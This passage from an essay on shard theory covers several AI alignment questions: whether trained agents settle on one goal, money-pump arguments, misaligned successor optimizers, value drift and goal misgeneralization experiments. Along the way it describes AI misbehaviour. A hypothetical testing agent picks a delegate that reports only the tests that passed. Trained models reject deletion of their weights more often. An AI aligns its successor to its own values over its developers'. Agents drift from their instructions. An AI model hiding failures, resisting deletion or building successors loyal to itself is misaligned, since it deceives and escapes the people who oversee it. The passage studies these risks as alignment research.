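Turner has described how a shard might get past such resistance. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious, and she wants him to be happy and to like her. Converting would achieve both, but it conflicts with her other values. The shards concerned with Rick favor going to church rather than openly pushing for conversion, and Alice finds herself thinking that going would be respectful, that church is interesting, and that she can always leave. Going to church is rewarding, a religion shard forms, and eventually she converts. One reader objected that all of Alice's shards use the same world model, so if it predicts her conversion, the shards that oppose conversion should respond too. Turner acknowledged this as an important uncertainty and suggested that some planning happens outside awareness. Another reader thought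 a shard could have the same effect without planning, through a pang of longing whenever Rick seems displeased.

Each of these obstacles could delay a takeover or limit how far it goes. Many adults who care about their health still have a weakness for sweets after decades of learning, which is some evidence that the obstacles work. But people can't edit their own weights, and they sleep, eat and get bored in ways that keep activating old shards. An AI system might have fewer such interruptions.

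### Does the thesis concede the critics' point?

Critics have long objected that shards would not last because something more agentic would take over. One participant in the March 2026 discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* made this objection, then noticed that LawrenceC's list already includes it. The participant wondered whether it was a criticism of shard theory or just one of its predictions.

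The commenter they were answering counted it against the theory. The commenter argued that shard theory describes animals better than adult humans, and that it doesn't rule out future systems becoming maximizers or treating reward as their target. The commenter expects these changes by default as systems become more intelligent and reflective, and sees delaying them as one possible strategy.

Shard theorists concede part of this. If agentic shards gain control, the claim that reinforcement builds many contextual influences describes only a stage of training, and the argument about nested objectives holds only for systems still in that stage. But shard theory does not imply that the winning goal will be reward. A health shard that keeps a candy shard from being reinforced may not concern reward at all. Shard theorists and their critics can therefore agree that one goal wins and still disagree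 about which one.

The thesis also refers to agentic shards in the plural. Several might remain, each too strong for the others to starve. They might reach a fixed compromise, which shard theorists call a values handshake, or keep pursuing different goals in different contexts. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott debate whether a highly capable agent could have goals that vary in this way. Gillen holds that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, while mattmacdermott distinguishes an agent that pursues one fixed goal everywhere from one that can pursue goals capably but whose goals, if any, depend on the context. If agents of the second kind can be highly capable, skill at planning does not by itself lead to one shard controlling the rest.

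A reply under LawrenceC's summary argues instead that the planner and the evaluator consist of shards, so an agent that becomes more coherent is still made of shards. That may be true, but only in the weak sense of "shard" that applies to every agent, so it does not rescue the argument about nested objectives.

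## Must a reflective agent made of shards settle on one utility function?

Training may leave an agent with several strong shards, none of which can eliminate the others. An agent that understood its own decision-making could deliberately resolve conflicts between them. Some writers think the result must be a single utility function, because any other arrangement wastes something the agent cares about. If they are right, the agent still ends up with a goal definite enough to compare with the base objective, however many shards training produced.

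### The values handshake

Turner describes this stage in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about training an AI to care about diamonds. He made up the details, and he chose diamonds to set aside the complexity of human values. Developers pretrain a robot by prediction and imitation, then reward it for approaching diamonds, at first in plain view and later at the end of mazes and chess games. Diamonds are present at nearly every reward, so the rewards strengthen the diamond shard more than any other, and it becomes active in most situations. Weaker shards form for power, reward, games and human approval.

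The agent becomes reflective because it keeps learning to predict its own observations, which depend on what it does. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. Someone who doesn't know this about themselves will predict that they can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating. An agent that predicts itself well will know which contexts activate which shards, and roughly how further training would change them.

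A reflective agent made of shards can notice that its shards interfere with one another. Suppose diamonds are nearby and the agent has a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. A subshard for seeing diamonds activates, so the agent goes to look at the nearby ones and misses the 100. If it had acquired the 100 first, it could have looked at the others afterwards. Acting in that order would be a Pareto improvement, meaning it would serve at least one shard's aim better and none worse. Turner expects the agent to keep removing such conflicts until it has one utility function that is active in every context.

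In the values handshake, the agent considers a plan to rewrite itself, predicts what it would do afterwards, and adopts the plan because its active shards bid for it. The shards don't have to negotiate with each other. Turner expects the resulting utility function to include terms for things like power and games as well as diamonds.

Two shards in conflict can both gain from a deal. Suppose one has a bargaining strength of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and continued conflict would waste a fifth of the agent's resources. Without a deal, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the total. A deal that wastes nothing could give them 0.70 and 0.30, so both gain. But any split that gives the stronger shard between 0.56 and 0.76 also benefits both, so the gain is a reason to settle but doesn't determine the terms. For example, dividing the saved fifth equally would give them 0.66 and 0.34.

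Let x and y be the shares of resources that go to each shard's aim. A utility function with diminishing returns, such as 0.7 log x + 0.3 log y, can represent the deal because it is highest at x = 0.7 and y = 0.3. The weighted sum 0.7x + 0.3y can't, because each unit counts for more when it goes to the stronger shard's aim, so an agent maximizing that sum would devote all resources to that aim. The weaker shard would get nothing, which is worse than the 0.24 it could expect from conflict.

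Fixing the weights also changes how the agent responds to context. The earlier agent with a juice shard and a friendship shard gave juice a weight of 0.8 when it was thirsty and 0.3 after a friend's message. If it makes one of these weights permanent, it will choose the same plan in both situations.

| Permanent weight on juice | Get juice from the kitchen | Visit the friend | Take juice to the friend | Winner in every context |
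|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (settled while thirsty) | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.0 | Kitchen |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | Take juice |
| 0.3 (settled after the message) | 4.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 | Visit |

In Turner's account, the handshake between shards includes only those active when it happens, so its timing matters. A human-approval shard in an agent that works alone might get no weight, unless thinking about people is enough to activate it.

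The agent could avoid this by agreeing to plan each evening using the weights that will be active then, as in the earlier test where it committed in advance to the visit. The handshake only needs to stop the agent from ranking the options for the same evening differently at noon and at six.

### Would reflection preserve the original values?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that the diamond plan would fail once the agent began to reflect. He expects training to produce shards for many things related to diamonds, such as glittering objects or being close to diamonds, and shards for understanding the world or using memory well. How these shards change under reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts.

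Soares observes that people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one by one, but they can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or might decide that their reluctance at close range was a mistake. The stronger feeling doesn't always prevail after reflection. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet on reflection they might side with the unease. Soares saw no argument in Turner's account that an agent would end up valuing diamonds after it reflected.

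Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would not adopt a utility function that produced none. This assumes that the agent has a strong diamond shard at the time of the handshake. The reply is convincing when the agent can see that a settlement is bad for diamonds, but less so in the bombing case, where the person's existing values don't determine which extension is faithful. Turner lists a similar open question about an agent that believes it is a robot and then learns that it runs on a server farm. It is unclear what its value of being near diamonds would then favor.

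Turner and Soares disagree about what the final objective would concern, but both expect reflection to produce something that the agent optimizes.

### Is a fixed goal the natural end point?

Ruthenis thinks shard theory describes a real stage in how agents form values, but one that comes before the single-minded maximizer and doesn't replace it. Such a maximizer is usually called a "wrapper-mind", a term from *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, an essay in which the AI blogger nostalgebraist questions whether we should expect such agents at all.

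A wrapper is an outermost loop that has one permanent goal, which nothing inside the loop can change, and decides which of the system's abilities to use. An AI that wanted paperclips might play excellent chess, but its skill would come from a routine for winning chess games, because the goal of making paperclips doesn't help it choose a move. nostalgebraist asks why a system with such routines, including general ones for planning and reasoning, would also need a wrapper.

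Humans are nostalgebraist's main counterexample. People plan across many areas of life without a fixed goal that governs all of it, and their goals change, often in ways they welcome. They still gained abilities far beyond those of other apes, so general ability doesn't require such a goal. The human case is weaker evidence about an AI that could edit its own weights, which humans can't do. The familiar argument that an agent will protect its goal from change assumes the agent already has a fixed goal, so it doesn't show where the goal came from.

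An answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* comes close to shard theory. It describes learned goals as a spread of possible goals that depends on the situation and shifts as the system meets new situations. Its writer expected such systems to be morally uncertain by default, but doubted that people could persuade a much smarter system to change its mind.

Defenders of the wrapper view point out that explicit values are useful. Suppose a man who is afraid of spiders bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He never pictures the night in detail, so his fear doesn't activate until he wakes with a spider on his nose. If he had worked out that he wants to avoid spiders, he could have checked the plan for them. Shard theorists reply that the check would only tell him there will be spiders, and his existing fear would still have to turn him against the plan. On this view, reflection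 lets a shard act in more contexts but does not replace it.

Ruthenis also argues from training in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. As in *Value Formation*, the argument assumes that the environment is too varied for a fixed set of heuristics, so the agent needs a component that writes new ones. Training would favor a component whose heuristics earn reward, and that component would need to be able to override older shards when they stopped working. An agent with such a component looks much like a wrapper-mind, though Ruthenis accepts that the agent's goal might be only a proxy for reward.

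A commenter under the post thought a collection of shards could use such a component without being governed by it. For example, a shard might prompt the agent to find its way back to familiar ground whenever it was lost, and the agent could call on the component, store what it produced and carry on as before. The commenter added that by the time an agent could do this, it would probably be writing heuristics for whatever it already wanted. Ruthenis replied that training would have time to point the component toward reward before the agent could interfere, but was undecided about the component's structure. The argument therefore makes it likely that a capable agent can generate new behavior, but not that one fixed goal controls how it does so.

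### Money pumps

Even if training builds no wrapper, a capable agent might need consistent preferences to avoid losing by its own standards. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they start with C, they would pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would then have C again and three fewer pennies, which philosophers call a money pump.

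An agent whose ranking changes with context can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose the juice-and-friendship agent has arranged to visit its friend, but ranks plans for the evening only by the weights active now. When it is thirsty, it gives up 0.1 points to change to an evening at home. After the friend's message, it gives up another 0.1 to change back. It ends up with the original visit and a loss of 0.2 points, which it ranks below the visit without the loss in every context. Anyone who could predict its contexts could make it lose points this way repeatedly, so the agent has a reason to settle on one ranking for each evening.

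An agent may also have no preference between two options. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, distinguishes two such cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates Completeness, the requirement that for any two options it prefers one or is indifferent, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

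Shards can produce gaps. Suppose an agent prefers one plan to another only if both its juice shard and its friendship shard bid more for it. Its options include these:

- A: take juice to the friend (bids of 7 and 7).
- B: visit without juice (3 and 9).
- A−: take juice but arrive late (6 and 6).

The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. If it can either take A now or move on to a choice between B and A−, it may move on, because it doesn't prefer A to B. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then take A−, even though it could have had A.

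The agent doesn't have to make that mistake. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After passing up A, it would take B rather than A−. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A− to B. One critic asked how this differs from acquiring a preference for B over A−. The difference is that an agent that hasn't turned down A may still take either B or A− when offered both.

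The policy doesn't help so easily when rankings reverse. When the earlier agent gives up points to stay home, it turns down the free visit, so the policy forbids it to switch back to a visit that now carries a 0.2-point loss. After the friend's message, though, it prefers that visit to staying home, so it can avoid the sure loss only by acting against its current ranking. Thornley's defense therefore works better for an agent whose shards leave gaps in its ranking than for one whose shards take turns being in charge.

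Thornley's larger point is that people often cite theorems for a conclusion the theorems don't support. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit those of an expected-utility maximizer exactly when they satisfy four axioms, one of which is Completeness. It isn't about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and finds his arguments for three of them, including Completeness, compelling. Thornley answers that the argument for Completeness works only against agents that don't follow a policy like his, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness.

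### Committees and contracts

Alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier offered a model for agents with gaps in their preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He describes someone who prefers to keep pepperoni pizza when holding pepperoni and mushroom when holding mushroom. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and every trade needed the consent of both. Wentworth shows that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options can be modeled as a committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and must all consent to a trade.

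He also applies the model to preferences that depend on the past. A financial market is hard to exploit, but it generally has no utility function of its own. Its holdings depend partly on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. Shard strengths resemble wealth in that they also depend on history, so two agents in the same situation may choose differently because different events reinforced them. But the comparison fails when the context changes, because a shard agent's weights can shift whenever it sees a drink or a friend, while traders don't spontaneously hand their wealth to one another.

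Wentworth's result concerns choices, so it doesn't show that a network contains committee members. It also leaves out uncertainty, which he calls a wide-open problem. He was willing to bet that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimizers rather than one, but that is a guess about brains.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after Soares persuaded him that the committee would do better by becoming a single agent. Soares argues in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) that an optimizing system should avoid path-dependent preferences because they lead it to pass up gains. Wentworth and David Lorell develop the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

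In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They could therefore reject both steps of a trade from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both want the result. To avoid this, each can promise not to use his veto, and they can choose how often the promises apply so that neither loses.

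David gives mushroom 1 point, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
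| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John gives up his veto, and David does so one time in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |

David would refuse the second arrangement, but both gain from the third, which leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged and turns all the mushroom into pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a preferential gap between each of these and a third option. The juice-and-friendship agent meets this condition with A, A− and B. If it keeps making such deals, it ends up with preferences that a single utility function can represent.

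They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and discuss several weaknesses. It assumes that John and David don't think ahead when they trade but do when they make the contract. The argument could still describe a trained system if gradient descent adjusted the system's preferences in advance, as a designer would. The value of a pizza may change as trading time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract might have to be a policy rather than a fixed ranking. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no odds that both accept.

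Wentworth and Lorell's argument also implies that people should be able to profit by arranging contracts that make a market behave like a single utility maximizer, yet most economists hold that real markets don't behave that way. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the opportunity may be real and unused. The lack of such contracts could equally mean that they are hard to arrange, even among people looking for profit. Shards would face a further difficulty, because a shard may be inactive when the agent settles the terms.

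### Avoiding losses without settling

In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley agreed that committees like theirs can lose, but blamed the committee's rule for making choices. Its members, John and David, veto any trade that makes them immediately worse off, regardless of what they turned down earlier or may be offered later. An agent could avoid the loss by using a better rule, without filling in the gaps in its preferences.

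Sami Petersen gives such a rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent compares whole plans and rejects any it ranks below another. Among the rest, it may pick any plan that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. In the juice example, the agent rejects the plan that ends in A− because A was available, and keeps the plans that end in A and B. Petersen proves that such agents avoid sure losses, including losses that their preferences merely permit. The proofs cover several standard ways of planning ahead, and cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen.

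After enough choices, the agent might still come to behave as if the gaps in its preferences had closed. Petersen calls this trammelling, and compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has started toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along, since it could have chosen either at the start. For agents that don't know which choices are coming, Petersen proves that no gaps close unless new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

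A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, when the agent picks its plan. That seems right for one agent following one plan, since its choices may fit a complete ranking from then on. But another copy of the agent could have picked a different plan, and no single complete ranking would then describe the choices of both copies.

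Decision theorists also disagree about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should handle chance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. Both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, so the dollar seems a reason to choose the first. But however the coin landed, the agent is choosing between one treasure plus a dollar and the other treasure, and it prefers neither. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that the agent should prefer the box with the dollar. A committee of expected-utility maximizers would agree unanimously, because the dollar raises every member's expected utility.

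None of these results shows what training produces. Thornley's policy requires an agent to keep track of what it has turned down, and Petersen's rule requires it to compare whole plans. A network that acts on whichever shards are active might do neither unless training rewarded it for doing so. It would also need a way to make contracts binding before it could gain from them as Wentworth and Lorell describe. Thornley hopes that developers will train preferential gaps into AI systems on purpose, so that the systems don't resist shutdown.

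If gaps in the agent's preferences did last, developers could still compare the preferences it has with the base objective. The juice-and-friendship agent ranks arriving on time above arriving late, and developers can check whether they wanted that. They can't do the same for bringing juice and visiting without it, because the agent has no ranking of those two options.

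## If a single objective returns, do further nested levels return with it?

Suppose that a trained agent does end up with one goal, either because one shard wins control or because its shards agree on a compromise. The ordinary question of inner alignment then returns. Whether the agent's own creations will pursue something else is a separate matter. An agent with one fixed goal might build nothing that has goals, or only things that share its own. Another level of mismatch requires three more things:

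- The agent builds another optimizer.
- The new optimizer's objective differs from the agent's.
- The agent fails to notice the difference, or can't correct it, before the new optimizer's choices matter.

A lasting mismatch requires all three conditions, so at each step it is less likely than any one of them alone. Suppose the agent builds an optimizer half the time, the new objective differs in 40% of those cases, and the agent misses or can't fix a quarter of the differences. The chance of a lasting mismatch is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. If the odds were the same at every step, the chance of at least one lasting mismatch would reach 64% after 20 steps. These figures are invented, but the long-run risk depends heavily on whether the odds stay the same from step to step.

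### Agents that already build models

The first condition is no longer hypothetical. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involve launching them, but adds that people are still central to the work.

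An agent that trains a model doesn't necessarily create an optimizer. According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, it is generally better to let the training process do most of the optimizing, which produces a network of well-tuned heuristics. Games such as chess and Go are exceptions. An agent that trains a small model to sort its email may therefore create no further nested objective, but one that trains a successor to plan for days probably will.

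Agents that divide a task among themselves already sometimes have different objectives. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifiers, agents that check answers, that reject answers which meet the overall goal. The verifier gives too much weight to its own job of admitting only answers beyond doubt. Anyone who knows the right answers can count the false rejections and adjust the verifier, so this kind of mismatch need not last.

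*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested handovers between agents and shows why correction can fail. The agents had instructions to maximize profit in a simulated stock market, while messages in the simulation pressed them toward environmental goals. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted from its instructions, but the newer models followed theirs for 30 steps. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see its record, some of them continued its drift, although their instructions still told them to maximize profit. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to pursuing profit.

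In another version, the agents had to minimize emissions for a while and then switch to profit. After a handover, most of the newer models recognized the new goal and invested new money to match it, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. So an agent can notice a mismatch and still not correct it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. The agents inherited another agent's work but weren't created by it, so the experiment bears only on the third condition.

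### Weak, strong and middling optimizers

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* gives a reason to expect the danger to be limited to optimizers of middling ability. A weak optimizer can't build another optimizer, so there is nothing for it to misalign. A strong one has good reason not to create a powerful rival with different goals, and is skilled enough to build optimizers that share its own. Gradient descent can produce an optimizer by accident, but a competent agent would build one deliberately, expecting it to serve its objective. Middling optimizers are dangerous because they can build another optimizer but either can't align it or don't realize that building it is a bad idea.

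In one of the post's examples, a language model trained to classify research papers develops an inner optimizer that summarizes papers, and this summarizer creates a model that describes equations in words. The summarizer grades the descriptions by how good they seem to it. It is competent enough to train the describer but not to tell when a description is wrong, so the describer may learn to produce false descriptions that the summarizer finds believable.

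The range depends on how difficult alignment is. Suppose an optimizer with competence c, from 0 to 1, succeeds in building another optimizer with probability c. If it also aligns what it builds with probability c, the chance that it creates a misaligned optimizer is c × (1 − c). If aligning is harder than building and succeeds only with probability c², the chance is c × (1 − c²).

| Competence | Aligning as hard as building | Aligning harder than building |
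|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

In both columns, the danger is greatest in the middle, but when aligning is harder, even a very competent optimizer remains fairly risky. A commenter on the post expected only a small gap between an optimizer's ability to create other optimizers and its ability to control them, because it could align them by the methods that had aligned it. The commenter worried more about detecting optimizers that appeared at random. In reply to a similar suggestion, the author said that an optimizer with the right objective but a faulty way of searching might create a misaligned optimizer by mistake. The author thought this most likely in the middle of training, since competence probably grows during training and an optimizer may learn to build other optimizers before it learns to control them.

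The argument is less convincing about strong optimizers, because a stronger optimizer can also build stronger successors. An agent may be able to align anything much weaker than itself and still be unable to check a successor that surpasses it. If each agent builds something more capable than itself, agents could remain in the middling range however capable they become. A wise agent might refuse to build such a successor, but it might also face pressure to go ahead. Another commenter made this point about people, arguing that developers can't realistically avoid models that optimize because they are more powerful and useful than models that don't. But the post's author thought that systems might surpass people in many important domains without doing any optimization of their own.

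### Does coherence stop the chain?

*It Can’t Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down* applies its dilemma about control to the common claim that strong optimizers tend toward one consistent utility function. If an agent's creations keep taking control, they spend its resources on their own goals, and the system as a whole doesn't pursue one consistent goal over time. So either some optimizer stops losing control to its creations, or lasting coherence is impossible.

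The reply to shard theory in the last two sections, which brings back a single objective, also counts against an endless series of further levels. Anyone who expects a capable agent to settle on one goal and keep it should also expect it to stop creating systems that replace that goal with their own.

The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that each optimizer is better than the last at aligning what it builds. In the earlier example, each step carried a 5% chance of a lasting mismatch. If that chance instead halved at every step, from 5% to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the chance of ever losing the goal would be just under 10%. Coherence can therefore be likely to last even if every optimizer faces some risk from what it builds.

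The post's author also had doubts about the argument. Perhaps a new optimizer isn't part of the system that produced it, in which case its victory wouldn't show whether its creator was coherent. The usual arguments for coherence concern agents that compete with one another, not what happens inside a single agent.

One commenter argued from the "Löbian obstacle" that no self-modifying agent can have a coherent utility function. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acted only on proofs therefore couldn't approve a successor just because it reasoned by the same rules. But the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor, and the agent could rely on strong evidence instead.

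The same commenter makes a more useful point, that a successor may care deeply about being loyal to its creator and still have to decide what loyalty means in situations the creator never imagined. If there is no objectively correct answer, there may be no fact about whether the successor's objective "differs", which would make the second condition for a further level vague.

In another exchange, a commenter asked whether people are "mesa-optimizers all the way down", since the body's cells sometimes compete with one another at its expense. The author answered that evolution shaped both cells and people, so neither is the other's base optimizer. Goal-directed shards likewise add no levels to the chain, because the agent didn't create them.

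A chain that stops losing objectives would preserve whatever objective it had at that point, which might not be good for people. An agent that wanted red things instead of doors could build loyal successors that also wanted red things. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 must work out how to align its successor with itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question based on that passage, about whether a model should make its successor loyal to the model's own values or to the developers' goals. The paper counts the second choice as the aligned one, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear.

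### What does a set of shards hand on?

If neither a takeover nor a values handshake has happened, the agent has no single objective to pass on, and what it gives a successor can depend on which shards are active when it decides. *Value drift threat models* compares this to people who write moral philosophy. They care about fun, but when they have to justify every thought to others, they often end up describing an ideal world without any. The post argues that a decision that settles a great deal will almost certainly leave something out.

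A reader named Justis objected that some momentous decisions are easy, such as saying no to a being that comes out of a portal and asks whether to destroy everything. The post's author answered that this is easy because refusing leaves other options open. It would be harder to decide whether to guarantee that humans exist forever, under a definition of "human" that seems slightly wrong. Designing a successor looks more like the second case, because the agent has to say in advance what the successor should care about.

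An agent could lose something by delegating even if none of its shards change. Suppose an AI agent runs software tests and has to pick one of two models to report the results for it. It has a speed shard and a candor shard, and it combines their bids by the weighted sum used earlier. The speed shard has a weight of 0.9 and the candor shard 0.1 while the agent edits a configuration file, but the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 while it writes to a person.

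| Candidate | Speed bid | Candor bid | Score while configuring | Score while writing to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns failed tests and reports every failure | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Reports only the tests that passed | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 3.4 |

The agent chooses a model while it is editing the file, so it picks the one that hides failures, though it would have reported those failures if it had written to the person itself. The chosen model hides failures in every context, and if it ranks its options by how few failures it reports, it has a single objective. Anything it builds can match or fail to match that objective. So the regress could start below an agent whose own values are contextual, even though that agent had no single objective for its delegate to match.

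The same post suggests that shard strengths may follow a power law, with a few strong shards and many weak ones. A successor would then receive only a small fraction of the agent's values. How much this matters depends on how steeply the strengths fall. Suppose an agent has 1,000 shards and passes on the ten strongest. If each shard's strength is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, those ten have only 39% of the total strength, so the successor lacks most of what influenced the agent. If strength is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the rank, they have 94%, and the successor would act much like its creator even though it lacks 99% of the shards.

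The post predicts that, over many generations, only the shards that survive every handover will remain. Curiosity about tools and the drives to gain power and intelligence are useful almost anywhere, so the environment keeps reinforcing them. Care for humans is less secure, because each successor may understand it differently, and nothing outside a very powerful agent could reliably correct the change. The agent might notice the change and stop it, but it might also see the change as moral progress, as people now see the rejection of slavery, or be unable to stop it, like an addict who wants to quit.

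Some of these outcomes can occur without a successor. A commenter pointed out that a rapid, permanent change of environment can be enough, because the agent then has to extend its values to strange situations without having approved the result in familiar ones. Counting the optimizers in a chain would miss this kind of loss.

### Can shards guard against drift?

Turner defines value drift as reinforcement substantially changing the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday situations. Credit assignment depends on what the agent is thinking, so an agent could in principle protect its values by controlling its thoughts. If a kidnapper stimulated someone's reward circuitry to try to turn them into an addict, the victim could vividly imagine saving a puppy, and the reward would strengthen their altruism instead. Turner later called this idea impractical for real people, though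 he thought an AI might manage it by adding exceptions to its own learning process.

One commenter argued that an agent can practically detach its thoughts from reality whenever a reward arrives only if such rewards are rare and predictable. The commenter added that the method addresses only drift caused by reward, not drift between an AI and the successors it builds. Turner replied that drift isn't always bad. A person may go to anger management because they want to change, and shards that favor helping people could steer an AI into situations that strengthen those shards.

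Shards can also protect a handover more directly. Before choosing, the agent in the testing example might picture a person reading the report from the model that hides failures. As Lang noted, predictions can activate shards, so the thought of the reader may raise the candor shard's weight to 0.7. The agent would then score that model at 3.4 and the honest one at 7.5, and pick the honest one, without having settled on one ranking for all contexts. This protection depends on the agent imagining the reader before it commits, and it fails if the agent predicts only that the tests will finish on time.

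In his story about an AI that values diamonds, Turner lists several advantages the agent would have over people trying to align AI systems. It could read and change its own weights, keep backups, and run copies of itself in a sandbox with automatic alarms. Its successors would probably run on modified versions of its own cognition, which it would understand better than people understand an unfamiliar network. The agent could undo a change that weakened its concern for diamonds if it still cared enough to do so.

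Testing has limits as well. If a successor would act against its creator's wishes in 2% of situations, 100 randomly chosen tests would miss the problem 13% of the time, and 300 tests would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. These rates hold only if the tests resemble the situations the successor will meet. A shard agent also has to judge the results, and it may overlook a bad one if the shard that would object is inactive.

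An agent's self-concept may affect what it protects. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined the model's "I" as its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no preferences or value judgments. The versions trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The versions trained to identify with their goal rejected a proposal to replace it only 8 points more often.

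The versions that identified with their model family matter most for the regress. They learned to define the family as something that stays the same when any one member changes. For every attribute except the family line itself, including their objective, they became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject a change. An agent like this could regard a successor with a different goal as a continuation of itself, and would have little reason to correct the difference. Hao and Ho also found that models with this kind of self-conception, when given control over a successor, tended to build it as their own continuation. In all of these results, models that had just learned a new description of themselves chose among labeled options in short written scenarios, so the results may not predict what an agent would do while training a real successor.

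## What do small trained networks contain: shards, search or both?

Most arguments about shards and coherence are about what training ought to produce, but researchers have also trained small networks on mazes, chess and a box-pushing puzzle and then looked inside them. Shard theory predicts separate influences that activate in different contexts, while its critics expect capable networks to search for good plans on behalf of one objective. Evidence of planning alone can't show which view is right, because several shards could share a planner. The critics also need evidence that the planning serves the same objective in every context.

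### The agent that ignored the cheese

The agent in *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* aims for a position because the exit was always there. Evan Hubinger proposed a test for this kind of mistake in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Langosco, Koch and colleagues carried one out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The walls changed from maze to maze, but during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

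Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still finds its way through unfamiliar mazes but uses that skill to reach the wrong place. They produced similar failures in other games, including one where the agent earns reward for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Shard theory can explain this easily, because collecting a key regularly came before reward in training.

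In CoinRun, a running and jumping game, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end and ignore coins elsewhere. Its actor learned to move right, while its critic learned to value a location, so no single learned objective described both.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, which supports LawrenceC's argument that varied training removes substitutes for reward. The maze results support it less well. As the researchers enlarged the upper-right region where the cheese could appear, agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

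### Two goals in one network

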